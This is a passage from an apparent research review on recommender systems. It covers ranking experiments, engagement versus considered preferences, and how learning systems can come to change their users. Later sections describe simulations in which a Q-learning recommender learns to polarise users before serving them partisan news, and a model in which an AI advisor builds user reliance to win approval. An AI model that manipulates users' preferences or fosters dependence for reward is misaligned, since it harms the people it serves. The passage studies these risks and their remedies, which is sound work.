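The dispute about users' own choices has been sharpest over YouTube. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) recounts that some early audits traced paths through YouTube's recommended channels towards radical ones. People do not necessarily follow those paths, however, and Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

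Viewing records alone cannot settle the matter. If someone watches a partisan video and YouTube then recommends another, which they also watch, the recommendation may have led them on or may have saved them a search. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed a method to tell these apart, which they called counterfactual bots and described in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. It works like this:

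1. Several automated accounts watch the same sequence of videos, copied from a real person's history. YouTube now has the same information about each account's tastes.
2. One bot continues with the videos that the person actually watched next.
3. The other bots ignore the person's later choices and follow a fixed rule, such as always playing the next recommended video or picking one at random from the homepage.
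4. The researchers compare how partisan the bots' later viewing is.

Suppose 40% of the videos a person went on to watch were partisan, compared with 25% of those watched by a bot that followed recommendations. The person's own choices would account for the extra 15 percentage points. If the figures were reversed, the recommender would have been steering towards more partisan videos than the person wanted.

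Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that bots that relied on YouTube's recommendations generally watched less partisan content than real users. The gap was largest for the users who watched the most partisan content. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly. The researchers concluded that recommendations had played at most a minor role in partisan viewing since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

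This is strong evidence that YouTube was not pushing typical viewers towards extremes in that period, but we can infer little from it about the years before 2019. The method also treats the person's history as a measure of their taste, although earlier recommendations may have helped form that taste. Bots have no opinions, so researchers can use them to test what a recommender offers, but not whether those videos would have persuaded a person.

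In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, people freely chose to follow conservative activists, but they did so more often because an algorithm had shown them such accounts. When ranking influences whom people follow, a study that treats followed accounts as pure choice will attribute some of the algorithm's effect to users.

### Small effects and missing ones

Sceptics can make a good case from these results. Three large experiments on Meta's platforms found no measurable effect on attitudes. Removing nearly all hostile posts from people's feeds warmed their feelings by only two degrees on a hundred-degree scale. When the YouTube bots followed recommendations, they saw less partisan content than people found for themselves, and most of the anger on Twitter was already in the accounts people followed. The summary of the Niskanen Center's podcast interview with Guess, *Are claims that social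 media polarizes us overblown?*, suggests that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization."

The main reply is Clementson's point that ranking also changes what people post, which experiments on a small share of users cannot detect. A simple model shows how much they could miss. Let a person's hostility be

Y = a + d·w + g·W

where w is 1 if the person has a ranked feed and 0 if not, and W is the share of all users who have one. The number d is the effect of a person's own feed, and g is the effect of living on a platform where everyone's posts compete for rank. In a small experiment on a platform where nearly everyone has a ranked feed, W is about 1 for both groups. The ranked group averages a + d + g and the chronological group a + g, so the difference is d alone. But the effect of ranking the whole platform is d + g. If d were half a degree and g five degrees, the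 experiment would find less than a tenth of the total.

This reply shows that the experiments leave something out, but not that it is large. Nobody has measured g, which could be zero, or negative if ranking rewarded considerate posts. Complaints from parties and publishers about Facebook's 2018 change suggest that ranking affects what people post, but they don't show how much this changed readers' attitudes.

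Experiments in which people leave a platform only hint at the effects of ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, from 2020, leaving reduced support for Trump, though the result missed the researchers' own threshold for significance. Quitting removes everything on the platform, including posts written to rank well, which a chronological feed would still show. But it also removes friends' news, advertisements and hours of screen time, so these experiments can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of those other changes.

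Present evidence supports the sceptics' claim that changing one person's feed for a few weeks has small effects on political attitudes. There is less support for concluding that ranking as a whole has small effects, because the X experiment shows that some effects persist after the algorithm is switched off, and no experiment has measured the effect on the whole system.

### An experiment that could decide

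To measure g, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities, such as countries, language groups or clusters of accounts that mostly follow one another. It could give 90% of people a ranked feed and the rest a chronological one in a randomly chosen half of the communities, and reverse those shares in the other half. Comparing the two feeds within each community would give d. Comparing people with chronological feeds across the two kinds of community would give 0.8 × g, because their own feeds work the same way and only the share of ranked feeds around them differs.

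The experiment would need to run for perhaps a year, since creators take months to adapt. It should include people who have just joined, because years of ranking have not yet shaped which accounts they follow. Researchers would also have to record what people post as well as what they see and think. If posts became angrier where ranking was common, and readers with chronological feeds in those places also became more hostile, the sceptics would be wrong about the whole system. If neither happened, their critics would lose their main argument.

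The number of communities matters more than the number of people. Members of a community resemble one another and hear the same news, so each additional person adds less information. With k communities and m people surveyed in each, the survey is worth about as much as one of

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated people, where ρ is the share of the variation in attitudes that lies between communities. If ρ is 1%, surveying 500 people in each of 100 communities is worth about 8,300 unrelated people. Surveying 10,000 in each, a million in total, raises this only to about 9,900.

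Communities also overlap, and a creator with followers in both kinds would adapt to some average of the two, which would make g look smaller than it is. Language groups would overlap less than clusters of accounts within one language, but there are fewer of them.

Browser extensions cannot test how a ranking change affects what creators post, because too few people install them to change what creators earn from a post. A platform would have to run the experiment, or a regulator would have to require it. A cheaper version would launch a major ranking change country by country, in random order, so that countries still waiting for the change could be compared with those that already had it. Nobody had such a comparison when Facebook changed its formula in 2018.

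## Whether clicks and watch time measure what users want

A ranker trained on clicks and watch time gives people more of whatever they respond to. How well this serves them depends on how closely their behaviour matches their considered preferences, meaning what they say they want on reflection. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the assumption that the two match closely. On this view, a viewer who plays a cake clip and skips a guitar lesson must have wanted the cake clip more.

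### The case for engagement

Behaviour has advantages as evidence of what users want. People spend time watching a video, whereas a survey answer takes almost no effort and may only be what the person thinks sounds good. Nearly everyone who uses a platform leaves a record of behaviour, and a single user has little to gain by faking it. A newsletter post, *In Defense of Algorithms*, adds that ranking saves people time and introduces them to music, films and books they might never have found.

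People can also leave a service that fails them. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 12 participants described quitting or switching platforms when recommendations became repetitive or stopped matching their interests. Companies watch for this, and at Instagram in July 2022, users' behaviour matched their complaints. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the company needed to take a step back from its new feed designs because people were frustrated and the usage data wasn't great (Fortune, 2022).

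Mosseri defended ranking again in September 2026, while Australia was consulting on a bill that would make platforms prompt users to turn it off. According to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, he told journalists that engagement can fall by up to 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops steeply. He said this happens because companies, brands and publishers overwhelm such a feed.

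Published experiments support the direction of his claim. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collected the public evidence after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. In the 2020 election experiment, a largely chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Several platforms also reported that people with such feeds were less likely to keep coming back, even after months or years.

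A 50% fall is much larger than any of these, but Mosseri was describing an upper limit, and likes and comments may fall further than time does. His claim that satisfaction fell matters more, because satisfaction is closer to what users want. The drop he claims at Instagram would also be surprisingly large. Facebook's 2018 ranking overhaul raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%, and platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that most ranking changes do not move satisfaction enough to detect. The Next Web gives no figure for the drop and notes that Mosseri left out well-being and regret.

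Even a large drop would show only that Instagram's ranking beats sorting by time. A feed ranked by something other than engagement might do better than both. The ranked feeds in the published experiments also used quality scores and many other adjustments, not engagement alone.

### A model of two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may wish the host would move the bowl. A host who judges only by the empty bowl will refill it either way. Platforms can make this mistake even if their only aim is to make users happy.

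In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self and sees items one at a time. With probability p, an item grips the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item until it loses interest, and nothing from items after that. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. Throughout the visit, the user gives up some other activity worth W per item.

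A visit therefore has two phases. The reflective self enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average, and then impulse holds the user for another p/(1 − p):

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose the other activity is worth 0.3 per item. The first feed gives a value of 1 per item and keeps a user for two items on average, for a net gain of 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4. The second gives 0.2 per item and keeps her for ten on average, for a net loss of 10 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 1.0. The second feed scores higher on every engagement measure but leaves her worse off. In the model, it could look just as good at first, starting with two items like the first feed's (v = 1, q = 0.5) and continuing with eight that she watches on impulse (p = 8/9).

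The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, however, and it stays away if it expects a visit to do more harm than good. So the ten-item feed wins only until users learn what a visit costs them, and then they quit abruptly. The model thus includes the defenders' point that people leave bad services. But the threat of leaving protects users less than one might expect, as the table shows for different values of p:

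| Chance that an item grips the impulsive self | Items per visit | Net gain per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 0.824 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 0.889 | 10 | −1.0 (she stops visiting once she knows) |

A platform that made visits as long as possible without driving her away would stop at 6.7 items, where she gains nothing from using it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when the platform can vary only p. Being able to leave protects her from a feed that is worse than nothing, but it doesn't ensure that she gets the feed worth 1.4.

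Longer visits can also be a good sign. If better content keeps the reflective self interested for five items instead of two (q = 0.8, p = 0), the net gain rises to 3.5. If the platform instead raises p to 0.75, the gain is only 0.5, but the platform sees the same average visit length of five items. The two changes often come together, because gripping videos can also be good, and the user's gain may then rise before it falls.

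The model assumes that users know what an average visit is worth to them, which new users don't. It also counts only the reflective self's interests, though an evening of silly videos may be a real pleasure that people are embarrassed to admit to. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, object to the more basic idea that satisfying people's preferences justifies recommender systems.

### Signs that behaviour and preference diverge

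Data on real sessions suggest that length alone reveals little about how people felt about them. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites research on 86,402 app sessions, in which the length of a session predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic it felt. How it felt depended instead on whether the person had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), an analysis of about 34,000 smartphone screenshots, similarly links regret to unplanned use that the app prompted.

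Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

Users also don't always behave candidly. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports a music experiment in which participants who believed they would get personalised recommendations pressed "like" and "dislike" more often and moved through songs faster. They seem to have been training the algorithm instead of listening to what they enjoyed. This mild form of faking may even help the system, but a skipped song then no longer means that the listener disliked it.

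### Retention and quality scores

Platforms already use other signals alongside engagement, such as long-run retention, which is whether people keep coming back over months or years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken that of the comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality terms for a random group of users, whose activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Cunningham and colleagues say that launch tests typically run for one or two weeks, which would have been too short to show the long-run effect in either case.

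Retention can therefore reveal harm that makes people stop coming back, but it can take a long time to do so, and finding the ranking weights that maximise retention would take many large, long experiments. Retention is also a coarse measure of value. In the two-selves model, the user returns whether a visit is worth 1.4 or 0.2 to her.

A quality score rates an item regardless of who is viewing it. The scores come from paid raters, trained classifiers or simple rules. They can counteract engagement predictions. In 2019, Facebook found that these predictions were higher for posts that its own system classed as low quality. But someone has to decide what counts as good, and viewers may disagree.

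Some platforms partly avoid this by promoting posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be more respectful and helpful. But this method is of little use for content with a narrow audience, such as a guitar lesson that only guitarists watch.

### Asking people

Platforms can also survey users about a particular post, asking, for example, whether it was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using such surveys. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of users' survey answers to the signals it used to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Platforms usually survey a random sample of users, so a few heavy users do not dominate the results as they do with clicks.

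Few users answer survey questions, though, and those who do may differ from those who don't, as with people who rate a chatbot's answers. Predictions of users' answers, like those YouTube uses for "valued watchtime", can also be inaccurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in actual answers.

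The wording of a survey also changes its results. Respondents rarely give less than four out of five, so YouTube tried a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose questions whose answers suit it. Former employees have claimed that Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

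Even accurate answers would not settle what to recommend. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item a value to the user, which they call enrichment, and a separate immediate appeal, which they call temptation. People choose by a weighted average of the two. Suppose someone puts a weight of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing |
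|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Good drama | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Celebrity clip | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user leaves to scroll and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the drama, he watches it and gets 6. Adding the celebrity clip to the list lowers his enrichment to 2. One of the paper's authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first Netflix DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

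Ratings also partly reflect temptation. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when rating than when choosing, but not necessarily full weight. If he weighed enrichment and temptation equally when rating, he would give the drama 5.5 and the documentary 5, although the documentary is worth more to him. The best recommendation also depends on what he would otherwise be doing. If he would be revising for an exam, it may be best to recommend nothing. The model suits services like Netflix and YouTube, where people choose what to watch, better than feeds in which they see each post as soon as it appears.

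A platform could instead ask people how satisfied they are overall, or how their lives are going. These questions come closest to what matters, but a single ranking change rarely has much effect on the answers. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with its new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues put typical effects on such broad measures below 0.05 standard deviations. By the usual formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. Few companies could survey that many people every fortnight to choose between rankers.

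### Telling the feed what to show

Users could also tell the system what they want, but on most platforms a few per cent of people at most use ranking controls other than following accounts. This low use does not seem to mean that the rest are content. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when hiding them was optional, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Neither figure is a clean measure of what people want, and the modest use of the non-personalised feeds that European law has required since 2023 is equally hard to interpret.

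Rarely used controls can still be informative. Facebook found that people gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when it used signals such as clicks on the "X" that hides a post, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. However, some users report or hide posts to harm a rival or a cause they oppose.

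Language models now let people give instructions in ordinary words. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes feeds built from interviews about what participants wanted. Participants preferred these feeds to a baseline 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. When people specified their preferences by a structured manual method, the figures were 33% and 28%. The interviews helped, but more than half the time people did not prefer the feed built from their own account of what they wanted to the baseline.

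On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests and give feedback in their own words. The company says recommendations can change within the same session, and that it combines the instructions with its existing signals. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the person does later. If the system treats the instruction as one more signal, the user cannot know when it will stop affecting recommendations.

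Suppose a user asks a feed for fewer disaster videos. The feed lowers their ranking score by 3 points, but raises it by 0.5 each time she watches one anyway. After six such videos, her request no longer has any effect. In the two-selves model, her reflective self made the request and her impulsive self may have done the watching, so a system that lets viewing cancel the request favours impulse. But she may also have changed her mind.

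Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while a softer request to "show less" could adapt to later behaviour. This seems sensible if people can tell which kind of request they are making. TikTok's topic controls, for instance, do not remove a subject entirely. Another approach is to keep asking users. *Compass* (2026) describes a feed that asks them to confirm or reject the match when a video fits one of their stored preferences. Only eight people tried the full system, and seven tried a version without these checks.

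### Differences between people

The gap between behaviour and considered preference probably varies from person to person. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes one way to detect it in individuals. Young adults used a mock feed of eight posts for a minute, then divided ten coins among the posts according to what they would like in an ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap if someone had engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or none. However, behaviour during a minute with a mock feed may reflect curiosity more than habit.

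There is little evidence that people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) are especially likely to stay on a feed longer than they intend. Khan, Knijnenburg and Dixon, in *Evaluating ADHD Users’ Experience with Commercial Recommender Systems*, developed an initial theory from six interviews, too few to show how common any experience is. *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD* (2025) tested 68 people with ADHD and 67 without on dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure users. The two groups did not differ significantly in recognising dark patterns, and those with ADHD avoided some of them more often. Participants with ADHD estimated that they spent 4.7 hours a day on social networks, and the others estimated 4.2, a difference that could be due to chance. An ADHD diagnosis may therefore be a poor way to identify who needs protection from a feed.

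Averages can hide such differences whichever signal a platform uses. If a feed gives nine users in ten a net gain of 0.2 per visit and the tenth a net loss of 1.0, the average is a gain of 0.08, so the feed would score better than no feed even if welfare were measured perfectly. YouTube has tried to address one version of this problem with a change to its recommender aimed at reducing unhealthy viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it.

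## When a system gains by changing its users

Even a platform that knew exactly what its users wanted today could change what they want tomorrow. An induced preference shift is a change in what users want or how they behave that the system's own outputs cause. Some researchers worry that recommenders will learn to produce such shifts, because people with strong or predictable tastes are easier to please. This worry combines three claims:

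- The system changes its users as a side effect.
- The system would score higher if its users changed in a particular way, which gives it an incentive to change them.
- The system has learned to change its users because doing so raises its score.

Each claim can be true without the next. Suppose the hypothetical video app shows so many cake clips that some viewers take up baking. If they watch no more than they would have otherwise, the app has changed them but gained nothing. Now suppose keen bakers watch twice as much as other people. The app would score higher if it had more bakers, but its ranker forecasts each viewing separately, so a clip that turns a viewer into a baker isn't ranked higher for what she watches next month. The third claim is true only if training leads the ranker to show cake clips to people who don't yet like them because those people will watch more later.

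Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise the score, "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and training would adopt that behaviour, and "pursued" if the learner actually behaves that way. An incentive in this sense is a relation between behaviour and score, and does not imply that the system wants anything.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument that recommenders will learn to change their users depends on four premises, and each is open to objection.

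A system gains by changing its users only if their state of mind affects its future reward. This seems likely, since a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong interests may engage more than people with mild ones. But the states that most affect reward could be harmless. In a simulator described in *Edge-Compatible Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations* (2021), showing less relevant documents can raise a "user state" that multiplies all later rewards by ten. The paper suggests that this state might represent interests nudged towards more valuable documents or, equally, trust in the recommender.

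Recommendations must also affect that state of mind. Research cited in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* found that recommendations shift people's ratings towards the system's predictions, and the 2023 experiment on X found that the platform's algorithm changed some political opinions. The main objection is that people resist influence. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically while many sources influence them in different directions.

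For a system to learn to gain by changing its users, training must credit a recommendation with reward that arrives later. Many rankers aren't trained this way, and those that are may increase reward without changing users' preferences. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a recommender that maximises a user's reward over their whole time on the service but treats preferences as persistent and unknown. Such a system can increase reward by learning what a listener already likes.

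Finally, the learner must be able to find the recommendations that change people in ways that raise its reward, and its data contain only weak evidence of which ones do. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) explains that at Pinterest, signals of whether people return are sparse, delayed and hard to attribute to particular recommendations. Only about 4% of the low-activity users in the study went on to sustained higher use. If a new taste takes months and hundreds of recommendations to form, a learner may never connect it to any of them.

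### How selection can reveal an incentive

A short-sighted learner can still end up with far-sighted behaviour if something else selects between learners. The first section described one of Krueger and colleagues' tests of this, in which learners predicted random numbers. Their other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
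|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward in the next round by 1. For a recommender, cooperating would be like showing a viewer a video that she enjoys less today but that makes her easier to please tomorrow.

The learners' training counted only the current round's reward, so they should have defected, and with ordinary training they did. But under the outer procedure from the first test, large populations often learned to cooperate, even when that procedure compared the learners after every round using only that round's reward.

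The reason is that a learner's past moves resemble its present ones. If a learner cooperates with probability p in every round, its average reward is

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

The term p is the gain from having cooperated in the previous round, and p/2 is the loss from cooperating now. The total rises with p, so a comparison between learners favours habitual cooperators, although any one of them would gain by defecting in the current round. When the outer procedure waits several rounds between comparisons, a learner's early moves also have time to increase its later rewards.

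This behaviour can also arise without selection. A Q-learning program whose objective left out future reward, and which had no outer procedure, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It seems to have credited cooperation with rewards that its earlier cooperation had produced. Leaving future reward out of the objective therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

A/B tests can reveal an incentive in the same way, because version B's score at the end of a month-long test reflects any changes it has caused in its viewers.

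Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so another learner inherits the effects of its move. This brought cooperation close to normal levels, though it remained as high as 20% in one setting. A platform running an A/B test could similarly reassign viewers to the two versions at random every day. The test would stop rewarding a version for changing its viewers, but it would also miss slow harm, such as the delayed fall in engagement from Facebook's extra notifications.

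Context swapping failed in a simulated news service where users became more interested in any topic they saw and visited more often if they liked what they saw. Selection between recommenders made users' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can increase it. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the simulation, context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it. Swapping had made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows a user the same favourite topic more often.

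### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as variables joined by arrows that show what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes one for a system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Arrows run from the user's original opinions to the system's model of those opinions, and from that model to the choice of posts. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, because people click on posts that interest them. It also affects the user's later opinions (labelled "influenced user opinions"), which then affect clicks.

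In the diagram, the system can have an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. The influenced opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions do not, because the choice of posts cannot change what the user thought beforehand. Without the arrow from influenced opinions to clicks, the posts could still change people's opinions, but only as a side effect.

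In the formal definition, U is the total reward, X is the variable in question, and U_{X_d} is the reward the system would get if X alone responded as though the system had made decision d. The system has an incentive to control X if, under every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

Everitt and colleagues proved that there can be no such incentive without a path. If there is a path, some set of numbers that fits the diagram produces the incentive, but the real numbers may not. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it cannot show that one exists or how strong it is. Its conclusions also depend on the arrows being correct.

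A proposed redesign rewards the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model predicts whether the user would click on each post if they still held their original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward. The predictions must exclude the effects of earlier posts, so the proposal includes training the model on posts offered individually.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) point out in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that a system relying on an old model of a user's preferences can miss changes it didn't cause. If someone becomes interested in politics for reasons of their own, the system will keep showing them too little of it. Updating the model would solve that problem, but the new model could again reflect the system's own influence on the user.

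### Estimating and penalising shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict, before a recommender is launched, how it would change users' preferences. The operator trains a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed users and what those users chose. The model infers from these choices how the users' preferences changed, and the operator uses it to simulate how users would respond to the new recommender.

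The next step is to compare the simulated preferences with "safe" ones, meaning preferences that the user could have developed without cause for concern. If xₜ is the item chosen at time t, r is its value to the user, uₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender and sₜ is the safe preferences, the distance between them is

D = Σ E[r(xₜ, uₜ) − r(xₜ, sₜ)]

Suppose a feed turns a cookery fan into a follower of celebrity feuds. A feud video might be worth 8 to her now but only 1 if the feed hadn't changed her, which adds 7 to the distance. Carroll and colleagues define safe preferences in two ways, as the user's initial preferences and as the "natural" preferences the user would develop if the recommendations were random.

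They tested this on simulated users whose choices became more predictable if their tastes moved to certain places. Over ten rounds, a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The penalised versions in the table also counted the items' value under both kinds of safe preferences:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
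| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by pushing users towards tastes that favoured its items. The same items had slightly negative value under the users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly, which shows that short-sightedness does not prevent side effects.

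Penalising the long-term recommender largely solved the problem, but engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but it is far larger than the differences that usually decide A/B tests.

These figures also assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers instead estimated the unpenalised long-term recommender's effects from records of behaviour, its values under initial and natural preferences appeared to be 1.28 and 2.05. These estimates made the worst recommender look much safer than it was, though it still ranked below the penalised one. The simulation shows that a recommender trained for long-term results can learn to change its users when it gains by doing so, but the researchers deliberately designed the simulation to produce this behaviour.

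### A recommender that polarises people first

Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" to mean a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement. They call tampering "learnable" if changing the user's preferences would raise the system's expected reward. The system "exploits" tampering if it recommends something that the same training would not have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

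They trained a Q-learning program to make 30 recommendations in a row from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing news source. Its only inputs were how often it had recommended each source and how often the user had clicked. It trained on five kinds of simulated user. The moderate left-winger, for example, began with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, 25% on a centrist one and 10% on a right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

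The program learned to treat these users in three stages. It first showed articles that revealed which side a user was on. Then it showed mostly articles from the opposing side, although few users clicked on them. For roughly the second half of the session, when the user had become more partisan, it showed articles from the user's own side. It used the same strategy on partisan users who had not appeared in training, but not on the centrist, whom it could not polarise.

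A simple calculation shows how this can increase clicks. Suppose each right-wing article raises the moderate left-winger's chance of clicking on a left-wing one by a tenth of its current value. Thirty left-wing articles would get 9 clicks on average, while ten right-wing articles followed by twenty left-wing ones would get 1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16. With only seven recommendations, showing left-wing articles throughout would get the most clicks, because there would be too little time to recover those lost on right-wing articles.

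In the actual simulation, the gain was much less clear. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept leading to the manipulative strategy even though a safer one would have done nearly as well. The result also suggests that an operator who discovered the strategy could have given it up with little loss of reward. But the comparison is imperfect, since about a third of the random recommendations to a partisan user would also have come from the opposing side.

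The simulation is good evidence that a standard learning method can discover a manipulative sequence without being told to manipulate. Its weakness is that the researchers supplied a simple, reliable way to polarise people. They based this on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but real people's reactions are far less uniform.

### Advice that makes people rely on it

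A system could also gain by making people depend on it, even if their goals stay the same. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot find the way alone.

In his model, published in August 2026, ε is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after each message:

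εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η is how much the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The advisor's reward is the user's approval, which by assumption is higher when the user already relies on the advice. In each round the advisor can either give the most helpful answer, for which η is zero, or accept less approval now to build reliance.

In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance costs 0.1 of approval and raises ε from 0 to 0.01. Reliance does not fade, and each later round then brings 0.01 more approval. If the advisor values each round at 95% of the one before, the gain over a session of n rounds is

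0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹)

This comes to 0.097 for 15 rounds and 0.102 for 16. The best policy therefore builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15, although the reward is the same. If the relationship never ends, the advisor builds reliance for 64 rounds and stops when the person follows its advice about 47% of the time.

Checking messages one by one does not prevent this, because no single message does much. Wiping the system's influence often enough, for example by ending the session after 15 rounds, removes the incentive. A fixed cap on ε limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but may leave the incentive in place. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed.

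The model's weakest assumption, which Oberman does not measure, is that reliance itself raises approval. He also leaves out changes in what people want, the loss of skills they no longer practise, and the possibility that people use advice to make better plans of their own. Relying on a good advisor can be worthwhile, and his measure of lost power counts help in the advisor's favour. The model is most useful for showing that the length of a relationship can determine whether a system gains by manipulating its users, as it does in the news example above.

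### Which changes are illegitimate

If the video app recommends a guitar lesson and the viewer comes to love the guitar, her new taste is an induced preference shift, and most people would think it a good one. A rule against all such shifts would also forbid teaching, because any good teacher changes what people want.

One approach, proposed in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), is to set a budget for how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy, along with a limit on each step. The baseline depends on the person's culture and stage of development. These limits would catch large manipulations, but they would treat a new love of music and a new hatred of one's neighbours alike if both were equally far from the baseline. The results also depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Random recommendations are a convenient baseline, but few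 people would choose to develop their tastes that way.

Another approach is to ask whether the person would endorse the influence. *Recommended Selves* (2026) draws on work that treats manipulation as hidden influence on behaviour that people cannot endorse on reflection. This test permits guitar lessons, but it is unclear whether the endorsement should come from the person before or after the influence. Someone made more partisan by a feed may sincerely approve of the result, while someone who has never heard jazz may see no reason to acquire a taste for it.

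It seems more promising to ask how the change came about. If the viewer learned that the app had shown her a lesson because she might enjoy playing, she would probably not mind. A left-winger who learned that a feed had shown her right-wing articles to make her angrier and easier to please would have good reason to object, even if she still held her new opinions. This test is hard to formalise, but it explains why many researchers try to remove the system's incentive to change users instead of specifying which preferences people should have.

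### Removing the incentive

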